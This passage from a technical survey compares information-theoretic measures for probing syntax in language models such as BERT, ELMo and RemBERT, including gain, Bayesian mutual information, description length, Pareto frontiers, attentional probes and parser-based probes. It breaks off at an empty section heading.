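Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, applying a function to a variable can never increase the information that the variable holds about something else. BERT computes a sentence's vectors from the sentence alone, so the vectors can't hold more information about syntax than the sentence does.

To show that they hold no less, Pimentel and colleagues assume that every contextual embedding is unique, meaning that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. There is then a function that turns the vectors back into the sentence, and the inequality applies to that function too:

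I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all three are equal. This also holds for a network with random weights if its vectors are also unique.

Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption informally. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove it for decoder-only Transformers, the left-to-right type that includes GPT-2. For any two different prompts, the parameter values that give both the same final vector form a set of zero volume. Randomly initialised parameters fall outside this set with probability one, and under mild conditions gradient descent never moves them into it. They also compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five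 billion pairs, and found no identical pair.

The proof concerns the vector of the last token and does not cover BERT or ELMo. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, a word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it, so *nurse* has the same vector in *The nurse opened a window* and in *The nurse who opened a window left*. The uniqueness assumption is therefore false for single words in such a model, although the vectors of the whole sentence still determine the sentence. A probe given only one or two of these vectors may lack information that comes later in the sentence, but it lacks the same information whether or not the model is trained, so this limitation does not help distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

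Nikolaou and colleagues also show how hard it can be to extract information that a model's vectors contain. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from GPT-2's vectors by trying one token after another until the resulting vector matches the observed one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. A version that tried tokens in random order took about 3,890 seconds, and an older gradient-based method failed completely. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction: the vectors determine a single correct input, but computing it efficiently is difficult. Even a perfect recovery would return only the words, and someone would still have to parse them to get the syntax.

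### Control functions and gain

Since the total cannot distinguish BERT from the sentence, Pimentel and colleagues compare it with what remains after they remove something from the representation. A control task keeps the vectors and changes the labels. A control function c does the opposite, keeping the real labels and replacing each vector R with a simpler one, c(R). The gain is the information that the replacement loses:

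G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The two control functions each replace a contextual vector with one that depends only on the word type, so the gain over the control measures what context adds. One uses fastText, a set of fixed word vectors learnt from large amounts of text. The other uses one-hot codes, which only number the words, so the probe has to learn an embedding for each.

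Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on Universal Dependencies treebanks in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer perceptrons with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The table gives some of their results, in bits. The last three columns show how much uncertainty about the label remains given each type of vector.

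| Language and task | H(T) | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean, part of speech | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Turkish, part of speech | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| English, dependency label | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Turkish, dependency label | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 |

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The largest gain, in Korean, was 0.27 bits, or 8.8% of the tag entropy H(T). Pimentel and colleagues infer that most of the information needed for tagging is already in the words, which makes tagging a poor test of contextual representations.

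For dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in every language, by between 1.2% in Turkish and 12.2% in English. The paper describes this as at most 12% more information than the control, but the percentages are shares of H(T), the total entropy of the labels. In English, BERT cuts the uncertainty left by fastText by more than half, from 1.00 to 0.45 bits. Whether the gain is small therefore depends on whether it is compared with the total entropy or with the uncertainty fastText leaves. The task is also easier than recovering a tree, because the probe receives the vectors of a word and its correct head and only has to name the relation between them, such as subject or object.

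In theory the gain can't be negative, yet the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative in six languages. Each estimate is the difference between two cross-entropies, each with its own KL term, so it can fall below zero if the probe fits BERT's vectors less well than fastText's. Comparing the two controls shows the same problem more clearly. As long as every word has its own fastText vector, fastText and one-hot codes both identify the word, so they hold the same information about its tag. The gain over each should therefore be equal, but in Turkish it was −0.13 bits over fastText and 0.52 over one-hot codes. This difference must come from how well the probes learnt from some 38,000 training words. FastText places similar words close together, so a probe can generalise to words it has rarely or never seen, which one-hot codes don't help it do.

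The experiment was designed to measure information, but it thus also measured how easily a probe could learn. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously. They add that with perfect probes, the gain would equal the information a sentence provides about a word's label beyond what the word itself provides. This amount is a property of the language and would be the same for any representation that preserves the sentence.

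### What differs between two representations

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearrange the same equations to show what goes into a probe's loss:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is fixed by the task, so the loss can be low either because the representation holds much information about the property or because the probe has come close to the true probabilities. Zhu and Rudzicz describe the second case as the probe learning the task, and they conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction between these cases is valid after all.

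The disagreement with Pimentel and colleagues is partly about terminology, since both papers accept the equation. Under the uniqueness assumption, every layer of BERT and even an untrained network hold the same information, so H(T) and I(T; R) are the same for all of them. Any difference in the loss of the best available probes must then come from the KL term. Pimentel and colleagues treat this term as estimation error, but it is the only one that can distinguish a trained representation from an untrained one. It depends on how closely a given type of probe, with a given amount of data, can approach the true probabilities, which is roughly what people mean by ease of extraction.

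Zhu and Rudzicz also use the decomposition to relate selectivity to gain. Measured in cross-entropy, each is the loss on a control minus the loss on the real task. Each then estimates an information quantity with an error equal, up to a constant, to the difference between two KL terms that nobody can compute. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless argue that the two criteria are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect.

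Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the label depends on the word type and the vector usually identifies the word, so the two are not independent. If the vector always identifies the word, it also determines the control label, and the control loss comes entirely from the probe's failure to memorise the labels. The equivalence therefore does not directly apply to the standard control task.

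Zhu and Rudzicz tested the relation between selectivity and gain on tagging with multilingual BERT, using more than 10,000 probe configurations. They report that the criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlation between selectivity, measured in accuracy, and gain was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They argue that these figures are similar to the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion. Those range from 0.06 to 0.18, so the comparison shows that all the criteria agree weakly. Selectivity and gain did lead to some of the same general choices, such as a small amount of weight decay, but ranking probes by one would give a rather different order from ranking them by the other.

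### Information that a learner can use

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the 2020 argument. They observe that its conclusion describes a limit: with unlimited data and computation, there would be no reason to use pretrained vectors at all. They therefore measure the information available to a learner that has seen only N annotated examples, written d_N:

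I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

The first term is the learner's cross-entropy when it predicts the label without the vector, and the second is its cross-entropy with the vector. The difference is called Bayesian mutual information. The learner starts with the same predictions in both cases, so the value is zero before the learner has seen any examples. As the number of examples N grows, the value approaches the ordinary mutual information if the learner can represent the true probabilities, and otherwise the most information that its family of models can use.

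Between these extremes, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. A language model can make information more available to the learner by processing the sentence, so BERT's vectors can be more useful to the learner than the words they came from. Their value can also be negative, because a learner with few examples may predict worse with them than without them.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on amounts of data ranging from a single example to a whole treebank. On English tagging, random word vectors slowly approached fastText's results, as they should if both hold the same information. On English dependency labelling with very little data, BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT had negative values because the probes overfitted their high-dimensional vectors, while fastText's values were positive from early on. With plenty of English data, ALBERT had the highest value.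 The ranking of the representations depends on the amount of data, which a single score at the end of training does not show.

### Description length and the online code

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, summarize the learning process in one number. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits, so a better probe shortens the message. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so a fair count must also include the bits needed to send it to him.

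The online code includes this cost without sending any of the probe's parameters. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random starting values, its training procedure and how to divide the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the probe on the labels sent so far. Since they have the same vectors, labels and procedure, they get the same probe.
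4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block.
5. They retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Alice has sent everything.

If t₁ is the size of the first block and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

The researcher only needs to add up the losses, so no one sends a real message. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and they roughly doubled the training data at each step.

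Consider 1,000 words with four possible tags, and two representations, A and B. The costs are invented for illustration.

| Labels | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.00 | 200 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.80 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 0.50 | 100 | 1.20 | 240 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.25 | 150 |
| **All** | | **550** | | **770** |

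After 400 labels, the probes for A and B are equally good, so an ordinary test at that point would show no difference. The code for B is 220 bits longer because B's probe needed more examples to reach that level.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which the sender explicitly transmits the probe along with the labels. The code treats each weight as a probability distribution and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. Training minimises the total number of bits needed for the weights and labels, which prunes unnecessary units from the probe.

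### Codelengths on ELMo

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control, using the two-layer MLP with 1,000 hidden units. The table gives online codelengths in thousands of bits. Without a probe, the codelength would be about 5,200. Layer 0 is ELMo's input embedding, before any context is added.

| Layer | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Tagging codelength | Control codelength |
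|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. The variational code gave similar results. At layer 1, it pruned the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

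Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe settings. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on real tagging in eight of them, but codelength was always shorter for real tagging. Ranking layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also gave opposite orders for two random seeds, while ranking them by codelength gave the same order. They conclude that using codelength removes the need to search for a suitable probe setting.

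The stability is an advantage, but Voita and Titov also call the codelength ranking correct, which assumes that real tags should have the shorter code. The design of the control task largely ensures that they will, because Alice needs the full number of bits to send the random tag of every new word, whereas she can often predict a real tag from the word's similarity to others. Even a perfect memoriser would therefore need a long code for the control task. The gap between the codelengths shows that real tags follow a general pattern in the vectors, but it doesn't show that the probe for real tags avoided memorising words.

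Codelength and selectivity also rank the layers differently. Real tags have a shorter code on layer 1 than on layer 2, but in the same table selectivity is higher on layer 2 (7.9) than on layer 1 (5.6). Anything that makes tags easier to learn shortens the code, including easy access to the word's identity, whereas selectivity is meant to discount that access. Codelength is therefore the better measure of where tags are easiest to learn, but it doesn't show how much of that ease comes from context.

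Codelengths need a baseline for comparison, and the size of the difference depends on how it is calculated. When Voita and Titov probed ELMo for dependency labels, the online code took 175 thousand bits on layer 0, 74 thousand on layer 1, and 106 thousand on a version of layer 1 with random weights. They conclude that context helps the random model less than half as much as the trained one. This is true of the compression ratio (the codelength without a probe divided by the codelength with one), which was 6.4 on layer 0, 10.5 on the random layer and 15.1 on the trained layer. In bits, however, the random layer saves 69 thousand relative to layer 0 and the trained layer saves 101 thousand, so the random layer achieves about two-thirds of the trained layer's saving.

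### Codelength and the size of the dataset

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) objects that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows, unless the vectors determine the labels completely. Each further label adds bits even after the probe has stopped improving. *Surplus description length* avoids this by counting only the bits above a loss that the researcher is willing to tolerate. In the example above, with a tolerance of 0.25 bits per label, the surplus is 300 bits for A and 520 for B, and adding more labels at 0.25 bits each would not change either figure.

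The compression ratio still depends on the size of the dataset. Another 1,000 labels at 0.25 bits each would raise the ratio for A from 3.6 to 5.0, even though its probe had learnt nothing new. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which probes for features of speech sounds, uses this ratio to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. Some of the differences between languages could therefore come from dataset size.

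Pimentel and Cotterell argue that surplus description length also grows without limit. They define it relative to the true entropy of the labels, which a probe with continuous parameters approaches but never reaches, so the small excesses keep adding up. Setting a tolerance somewhat above the lowest achievable loss avoids this, but the researcher has to choose the tolerance, and a different choice may reverse the ranking of two representations. Because the lowest achievable loss is often unknown, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses the trained model's test loss instead, and the result can be computed for a dataset of any size.

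### Recent uses and one alternative

Researchers have adopted description length mainly because they distrust accuracy. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it because ordinary probing results depend heavily on the probe's settings. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, treats it as settled that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, and that accuracy therefore means little without a baseline.

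*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time series model, combines codelength with a control task. Under its test, a selective probe should shorten the code for the real labels, while the code for the control labels should be about as long as it would be without a probe, or longer. The two-layer MLP on ELMo would fail this test badly, since it compressed the random tags by a factor of 7 to 17. But the test would be too strict for control labels tied to word types, because words recur in text and any probe that can memorise them will compress such labels.

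In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that all these measures train the probe on correct answers. They instead train the language model itself by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, and measure how much its performance improves. In one experiment, they gave two versions of the same model identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained an average of 13.7 percentage points over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. The method addresses the worry that a probe learns the task from its labels, but it changes the model, and the experiments concern reasoning tasks such as arithmetic. It measures what further training can bring out of a model rather than what is easy to extract from its existing vectors.

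### Choosing a measure for syntax

Each quantity depends on decisions that a researcher should report with the result.

| Quantity | Question it answers | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much could an ideal probe find out about the property? | The property, and a probe good enough to make the bound tight |
| Gain | How much does the representation add to a simpler one? | The control function, and a probe for each side |
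| Bayesian mutual information | How much can this learner use after N examples? | The learner, its starting assumptions and N |
| Online codelength | How many bits does it take to learn and transmit these labels? | The probe, its training, the blocks and the dataset |
| Surplus description length | How costly is it to learn to a given standard? | The same, plus the tolerated loss |

Mutual information is in principle the measure least dependent on the probe, but under the uniqueness assumption it does not distinguish a trained encoder from an untrained one. The measures relevant to the claim that BERT makes syntax accessible are those that limit the learner. Hewitt and Manning limited theirs to a linear map, a kind of restriction that Pimentel and Cotterell call arbitrary. Limiting the number of examples is arguably closer to what "easy" means, but Pimentel and Cotterell still had to specify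 a family of probes in their experiments. Plotting accuracy against probe complexity makes that choice visible but does not remove it.

The experiments on codelength and gain described here used probes that predicted tags, or labels for edges that the researcher had already supplied, and none recovered a whole tree. A structural probe predicts distances and assigns no probabilities to trees, so it has no cross-entropy from which to calculate codelength or gain. To apply these measures to the claim that BERT's vectors contain syntax trees, a researcher would need a probe that assigns a probability to every possible head of a word, as many parsers do.

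## Deep parsers used as probes

Some researchers use a full parser as their probe. Its score covers the whole tree instead of isolated words or edges, but the parser may have learnt much of the syntax from the treebank it was trained on. How much it can learn this way depends mainly on whether any of its trainable layers combines information from across the sentence.

### Inside a biaffine parser

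A common choice is the biaffine parser, which Dozat and Manning published in 2017. It processes a sentence in five steps.

1. A recurrent network, called an LSTM, reads the sentence in both directions. It replaces each word's input vector with a new one that can depend on every other word. Some parsers use attention layers for this step.
2. Two MLPs transform each vector separately. One produces a vector for the word as a possible head, and the other a vector for the word as a dependent.
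3. The biaffine layer multiplies these vectors by a learned matrix W to score word i as the head of word j: lᵢⱼ = hᵢ(head) · W · hⱼ(dependent). The full version adds simpler terms, for example because some words rarely have dependents.
4. A softmax turns the scores for each word j into probabilities: p(i is the head of j) = exp(lᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(lₖⱼ).
5. A tree algorithm picks the most probable set of heads that forms a tree.

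Suppose the scores for the head of *a* in *The nurse opened a window* are 4 for *window*, 2 for *opened*, 1 for *nurse* and 0 for each of the other candidates (*The*, *a* itself and an artificial root). The softmax gives *window* a probability of 0.81 and *opened* 0.11.

The LSTM is the only trainable part of the parser that can combine all the words in the sentence, so it is where the parser can learn to work out sentence structure itself. The MLPs and the biaffine layer are also trainable, but they work on only one or two words at a time. The softmax and the tree algorithm compare candidates across the whole sentence but have no parameters to train.

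The LSTM's importance is clearest with fixed word vectors. In *The nurse opened the window*, both occurrences of *the* have the same vector (ignoring the capital letter). Without the LSTM, every candidate head gets the same score for both, so the parser attaches both to the same noun and at least one attachment is wrong. With the LSTM, the two occurrences get different vectors, and the parser can learn that *the* usually attaches to the next noun. Control tasks cannot detect this kind of learning. Parsers worked this way before ELMo and BERT existed.

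In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) therefore removed the parser's LSTM before using the parser as a probe. The reduced parser can score pairs of words but cannot add context from the rest of the sentence.

### Recovering neighbouring words from one vector

Researchers often justify such restrictions by arguing that a probe given only one or two vectors cannot compute anything complicated about the sentence, so if it succeeds, the structure must already have been in the vectors. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) dispute this in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. The language model has already mixed information from other words into each vector, and that information might only identify the nearby words.

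To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a word and its neighbours from the word's own vector. Each position, from three words before to three words after, had a separate classifier with a single hidden layer of 64 units. The English training data contained 43,124 examples, and the classifiers chose among 8,282 word types. Accuracies are in per cent, and the BERT row gives the best layer's accuracy for each position.

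| Vector | Word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two away | Three away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, best layer | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| ELMo, input embedding | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 72.9 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 |

The input embeddings contain no context, so the 11% or 12% accuracy in identifying adjacent words from them reflects only which words tend to occur together. By contrast, one BERT vector is enough to identify the next word more than 60% of the time. This figure probably understates what a probe could use, because Kunz and Kuhlmann counted only exact matches. Mistaking *window* for *windows* would count as an error, although a probe could use either word to determine that a noun comes next.

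A probe could find edges by using what a word's vector encodes about neighbouring words. If the vector for *a* indicates that the next word is *window*, a probe that has learnt to attach articles to a following noun will get the edge right, whether or not the vector represents a tree. Kunz and Kuhlmann call the general version of this idea the context-only hypothesis, under which the probe uses only information about the identity of neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should first be able to reject this hypothesis.

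The hypothesis also offers another explanation for why probes tend to find parts of speech in a model's lower layers and syntactic relations in its middle layers. In BERT, adjacent words are easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, and words two or three positions away from layers 5 and 6. Tagging depends mostly on adjacent words and parsing on a wider context, so differences in what each layer retains about nearby words could produce this pattern.

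The experiment shows that this information is available but does not show that syntactic probes rely on it. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not measure how many edges a probe could recover from neighbouring words alone. Accuracy also falls steeply with distance, so the hypothesis more easily explains the edge between *a* and *window* than one that spans a relative clause.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested whether a weaker probe would give a clearer answer. If syntax is easy to extract from a contextual layer, that layer should have its largest advantage over the input embeddings when the probe is small or has little training data. They compared BERT's layer 6 with its input embeddings on two tasks: naming the relation between a word and its head, and deciding whether one word is the head of another. When the probe had very few hidden units, the two layers performed almost equally well. The input embeddings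 did better with up to 1,024 training examples on the first task and up to 512 on the second. They suggest that the simplest relations, such as the one between an article and its noun, are quicker to learn when the vector identifies the word clearly.

When a probe has little training data, its accuracy also depends on the length of the vectors. ELMo's input embeddings have 512 dimensions and its contextual layers have 1,024. Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which doubles its length without adding information. The original embeddings had been less accurate than layer 1 at every amount of training data, but the doubled ones were more accurate at naming relations with up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, layer 1 was more accurate, at 85.7% to 72.9%. Higher accuracy with little data therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a representation contains more syntax.

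### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues respond to the problem of probe size by training many probes and plotting each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier that shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity.

They argue that optimising only for accuracy or only for simplicity gives a useless answer. The most accurate probe measures what the sentence contains, whatever the representation. The simplest probes favour one-hot codes, because word identity is the single most useful fact for many tasks and one-hot codes make it trivially available.

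For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the probe's matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, they measured it by the probe's ability to memorise, shuffling the labels in the training set and testing how accurately the probe could reproduce them. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this method gives each occurrence of a word a separate random label and measures accuracy on the training data.

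The Pareto hypervolume summarises a frontier as the area under it. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and the optimal probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and accuracies of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75. The area is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.51. A higher value means probes reach good accuracy at lower complexity. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without a plot of the frontier.

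When Pimentel and colleagues measured probe complexity by nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot codes beat BERT at tagging parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity. In English, a lookup table correctly tagged 86% of words and labelled 68% of dependency edges. They therefore proposed full dependency parsing as a harder task than these two.

For this they used the biaffine parser without its LSTM. They measured the parser's complexity by shuffling the heads within each sentence and testing how well the parser could memorise the shuffled heads. The table shows BERT's hypervolume minus fastText's on each task, with memorisation as the measure of complexity.

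| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Labelling given edges | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Parsing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

BERT's lead over fastText is considerably larger for parsing than for labelling edges in Basque, English and Finnish. In Turkish it is barely larger, and in Marathi fastText stays slightly ahead. The Marathi treebank is very small, which may put BERT's longer vectors at a disadvantage.

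Pimentel and colleagues take the wider lead to mean that contextual representations encode much more syntax. But fastText vectors contain no word order, and without an LSTM the parser cannot add it. With these vectors, the parser cannot even learn to attach each word to its neighbour. In English, fastText's hypervolume is 0.40, barely above the 0.39 of random vectors that only identify the word, while BERT's is 0.57. Some of BERT's lead must come from information about position and nearby words, and the experiment does not show how much.

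The complexity axis also depends on the representation being probed, because each representation has its own shuffled-label scores. The same parser appears more complex on a representation that makes memorisation easier. The choice of complexity measure matters too. With nuclear norm as the measure, one-hot codes still do best for the simplest parsers.

### A probe in the shape of an attention head

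In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose a less arbitrary way to limit a probe: giving it exactly the same form as a component of the language model. The probe's score then estimates how much information that component could extract from its input.

They chose the attention head, since attention is the only part of a Transformer that combines information from different words. A head multiplies each word's vector r by two matrices, K and Q, and scores each pair of words:

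αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)ᵀ (Q rⱼ)

A softmax converts these scores into weights. In the language model, the weights determine how much each word's new vector draws on the other words' vectors. The attentional probe starts with random K and Q and trains them on a treebank so that the weights identify syntactic heads. It resembles a biaffine parser without the LSTM and MLPs, so it is a full parser with little depth.

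The probability of a tree is the product of the weights of its attachments, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. If all five correct attachments in *The nurse opened a window* (including *opened* to the root) have a weight of 0.8, their product is 0.33. The division is necessary because some weight also goes to sets of attachments that contain loops. The matrix-tree theorem gives the sum without listing every tree, which would take far too long.

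The probe assigns a probability to the correct tree, so Pimentel and colleagues can use cross-entropy to express its success in bits. They report V-information, which is how much the best probe of a given form can reduce uncertainty about the tree. For comparison, they use a deep network to estimate the total information an English sentence contains about its tree, and get 31.2 bits.

| Model | Best layer | Attentional probe (bits) | Share of 31.2 bits |
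|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The results were similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but much lower for an untrained BERT-style model. Forcing K and Q to be equal, which makes the probe more like a structural probe, reduced the best English result to 23 bits. A symmetric probe seems to miss a lot of information that an ordinary attention head could extract.

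The percentages are uncertain because the 28.0 and 31.2 bits both come from trained networks that may fall short of the best possible result, so the true share could be higher or lower. The 3.2-bit gap is also more significant than it looks as a percentage. If both estimates start from the same initial uncertainty, the probability that the attentional probe gives the correct tree is, in geometric mean, about a ninth of what the deep network gives it.

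This probe was trained on a treebank, whereas BERT's own heads were trained to predict words. When Pimentel and colleagues built trees from the weights of BERT's existing heads, no head's trees closely resembled the correct ones. This does not show that BERT makes no use of syntax, because several heads might each handle a few relations. Pimentel and colleagues describe their figure as an upper limit on what a head actually extracts, and leave open how close a real head comes to it.

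The comparison with the untrained model doesn't rule out the context-only hypothesis either. Training may make BERT's vectors represent trees better, but it may also make nearby words easier to identify from them.

### An encoder-decoder that receives the tree as input

In *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) use a powerful probe and try to isolate BERT's contribution by removing inputs. Their RH Probe predicts the Penn Treebank's constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases. A five-layer recurrent encoder reads the sentence's vectors, and a decoder outputs the tree as a string of brackets and labels. Both can combine information across the sentence, so the probe is well equipped to learn syntax on its own.

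The probe can receive part-of-speech tags and Roark-Hollingshead (RH) distances as well as word vectors. An RH distance measures the height of the smallest phrase containing two adjacent words, relative to the height of the whole tree. If the phrase has height h and the tree has height H, the distance is (h − 2)/(H − 1).

In *The nurse opened a window*, *The nurse* and *a window* are noun phrases of height 3, *opened a window* is a verb phrase of height 4, and the sentence has height 5. The distances between successive words are therefore 1/4, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The largest distance marks the main division, between *nurse* and *opened*, and the next largest separates *opened* from *a window*. Niu and colleagues prove that these distances are enough to reconstruct any unlabelled binary tree.

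They trained the probe on different combinations of inputs. The table shows what percentage of outputs formed a valid tree and what percentage matched the correct tree exactly, without and with labels.

| Input | Valid tree | Exact, unlabelled | Exact, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| word2vec | 11.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| RH distances | 14.7 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| RH distances and tags | 16.5 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
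| BERT, RH distances and tags | 18.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| word2vec, RH distances and tags | 20.9 | 8.0 | 6.4 |

Niu and colleagues conclude that BERT contains important syntactic information, but not enough to reproduce syntax in full. They report that removing word vectors lowers the probe's performance, but removing BERT's vectors lowers only the share of valid trees and raises both exact-match scores. Word2vec, which assigns one fixed vector to each word type, does better than BERT on all three measures when the probe also has the distances and tags.

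The result for RH distances alone damages the design most. These distances fully determine the unlabelled tree, so a competent probe should get nearly every tree right, but this one got only 7.7% right. If the probe fails even when its input contains the answer, its failure to recover trees from BERT is weak evidence about BERT. Niu and colleagues also chose the probe's settings using only BERT vectors as input, so those settings may not have suited the other inputs.

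In a second test, they trained the probe on all three inputs and then replaced one with random noise. Labelled exact matches fell from 5.7% to 2.2% when they randomised the RH distances, to 0.3% when they randomised BERT's vectors and to zero when they randomised the tags. The trained probe clearly depended on BERT's vectors, although the first experiment had shown that a probe could do about as well without them. A network that has learnt to combine several hundred BERT values with a single RH distance may fail when those values become noise, even if other inputs contain the same information.

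### RemBERT's low probe score and accurate parser

The language model stayed fixed in all the experiments so far. People who want the best possible parser usually fine-tune the language model too, by training its weights on the treebank along with the parser's. The entire language model then acts as the parser's first step, and training changes the vectors that a probe would have examined.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Sort by Structure*, tested whether a small linear probe can predict which language model will make the best parser after fine-tuning. Their DepProbe adds to the structural probe a second linear map that predicts edge labels and the root, so it produces labelled, directed trees. It has 51,000 to 190,000 trainable parameters, compared with 14 million to 583 million for the fine-tuned biaffine parsers. They compared DepProbe with these parsers on 46 pairs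 of a language model and a target language, covering nine languages.

The probe correctly predicted which of two models would make the better parser in 79% of comparisons. Most of its mistakes involved RemBERT, a multilingual model with 32 layers. Without RemBERT, the figure rose to 89%.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also trained a biaffine parser on RemBERT's fixed vectors. The table compares RemBERT with multilingual BERT (mBERT) by labelled attachment score, the percentage of words given the correct head and label.

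| Language | Linear probe: mBERT / RemBERT | Biaffine, fixed vectors: mBERT / RemBERT | Biaffine, fine-tuned: mBERT / RemBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.5 / 41.6 | 74 / 56 | 90.0 / 92.2 |
| Hebrew | 60.2 / 11.6 | 69 / 52 | 86.7 / 90.5 |
| Chinese | 49.1 / 5.2 | 58 / 39 | 84.6 / 85.3 |
| Ancient Greek | 41.6 / 15.3 | 46 / 54 | 73.1 / 87.7 |

In most languages, RemBERT is well behind mBERT under both methods that keep its vectors fixed, and overtakes it only after fine-tuning. The models' ranking therefore depends mainly on whether the representations are fine-tuned, rather than on how deep the probe is. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that RemBERT initially contains less information about dependencies but is a good starting point for learning them.

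The linear form of the probe seems to explain a good part of RemBERT's disadvantage, although they also conclude that it is not what holds the model back. In Hebrew, mBERT's lead over RemBERT shrinks from 48.6 points under the linear probe to 17 under the biaffine parser with fixed vectors. In Ancient Greek, mBERT leads under the linear probe but trails by 8 points under the parser. Much of the syntactic information in RemBERT's vectors appears to be in a form that a linear map cannot extract.

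The reason for RemBERT's behaviour is uncertain. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues think the most likely cause is that it uses separate tables of vectors for reading words in and for predicting them. But RemBERT was the only model tested with this design and was also larger than the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of size.

Accuracy after fine-tuning thus measures how well a model can learn to parse, which may differ greatly from the syntactic information already available in its vectors. Mao and colleagues found a similar difference in arithmetic when they compared two versions of the language model OLMo. Both solved 3.5% of a set of problems at first, but after the same further training, with rewards for correct answers, one solved 8.5% and the other 55% in their best runs.

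### Training the same parser on a baseline

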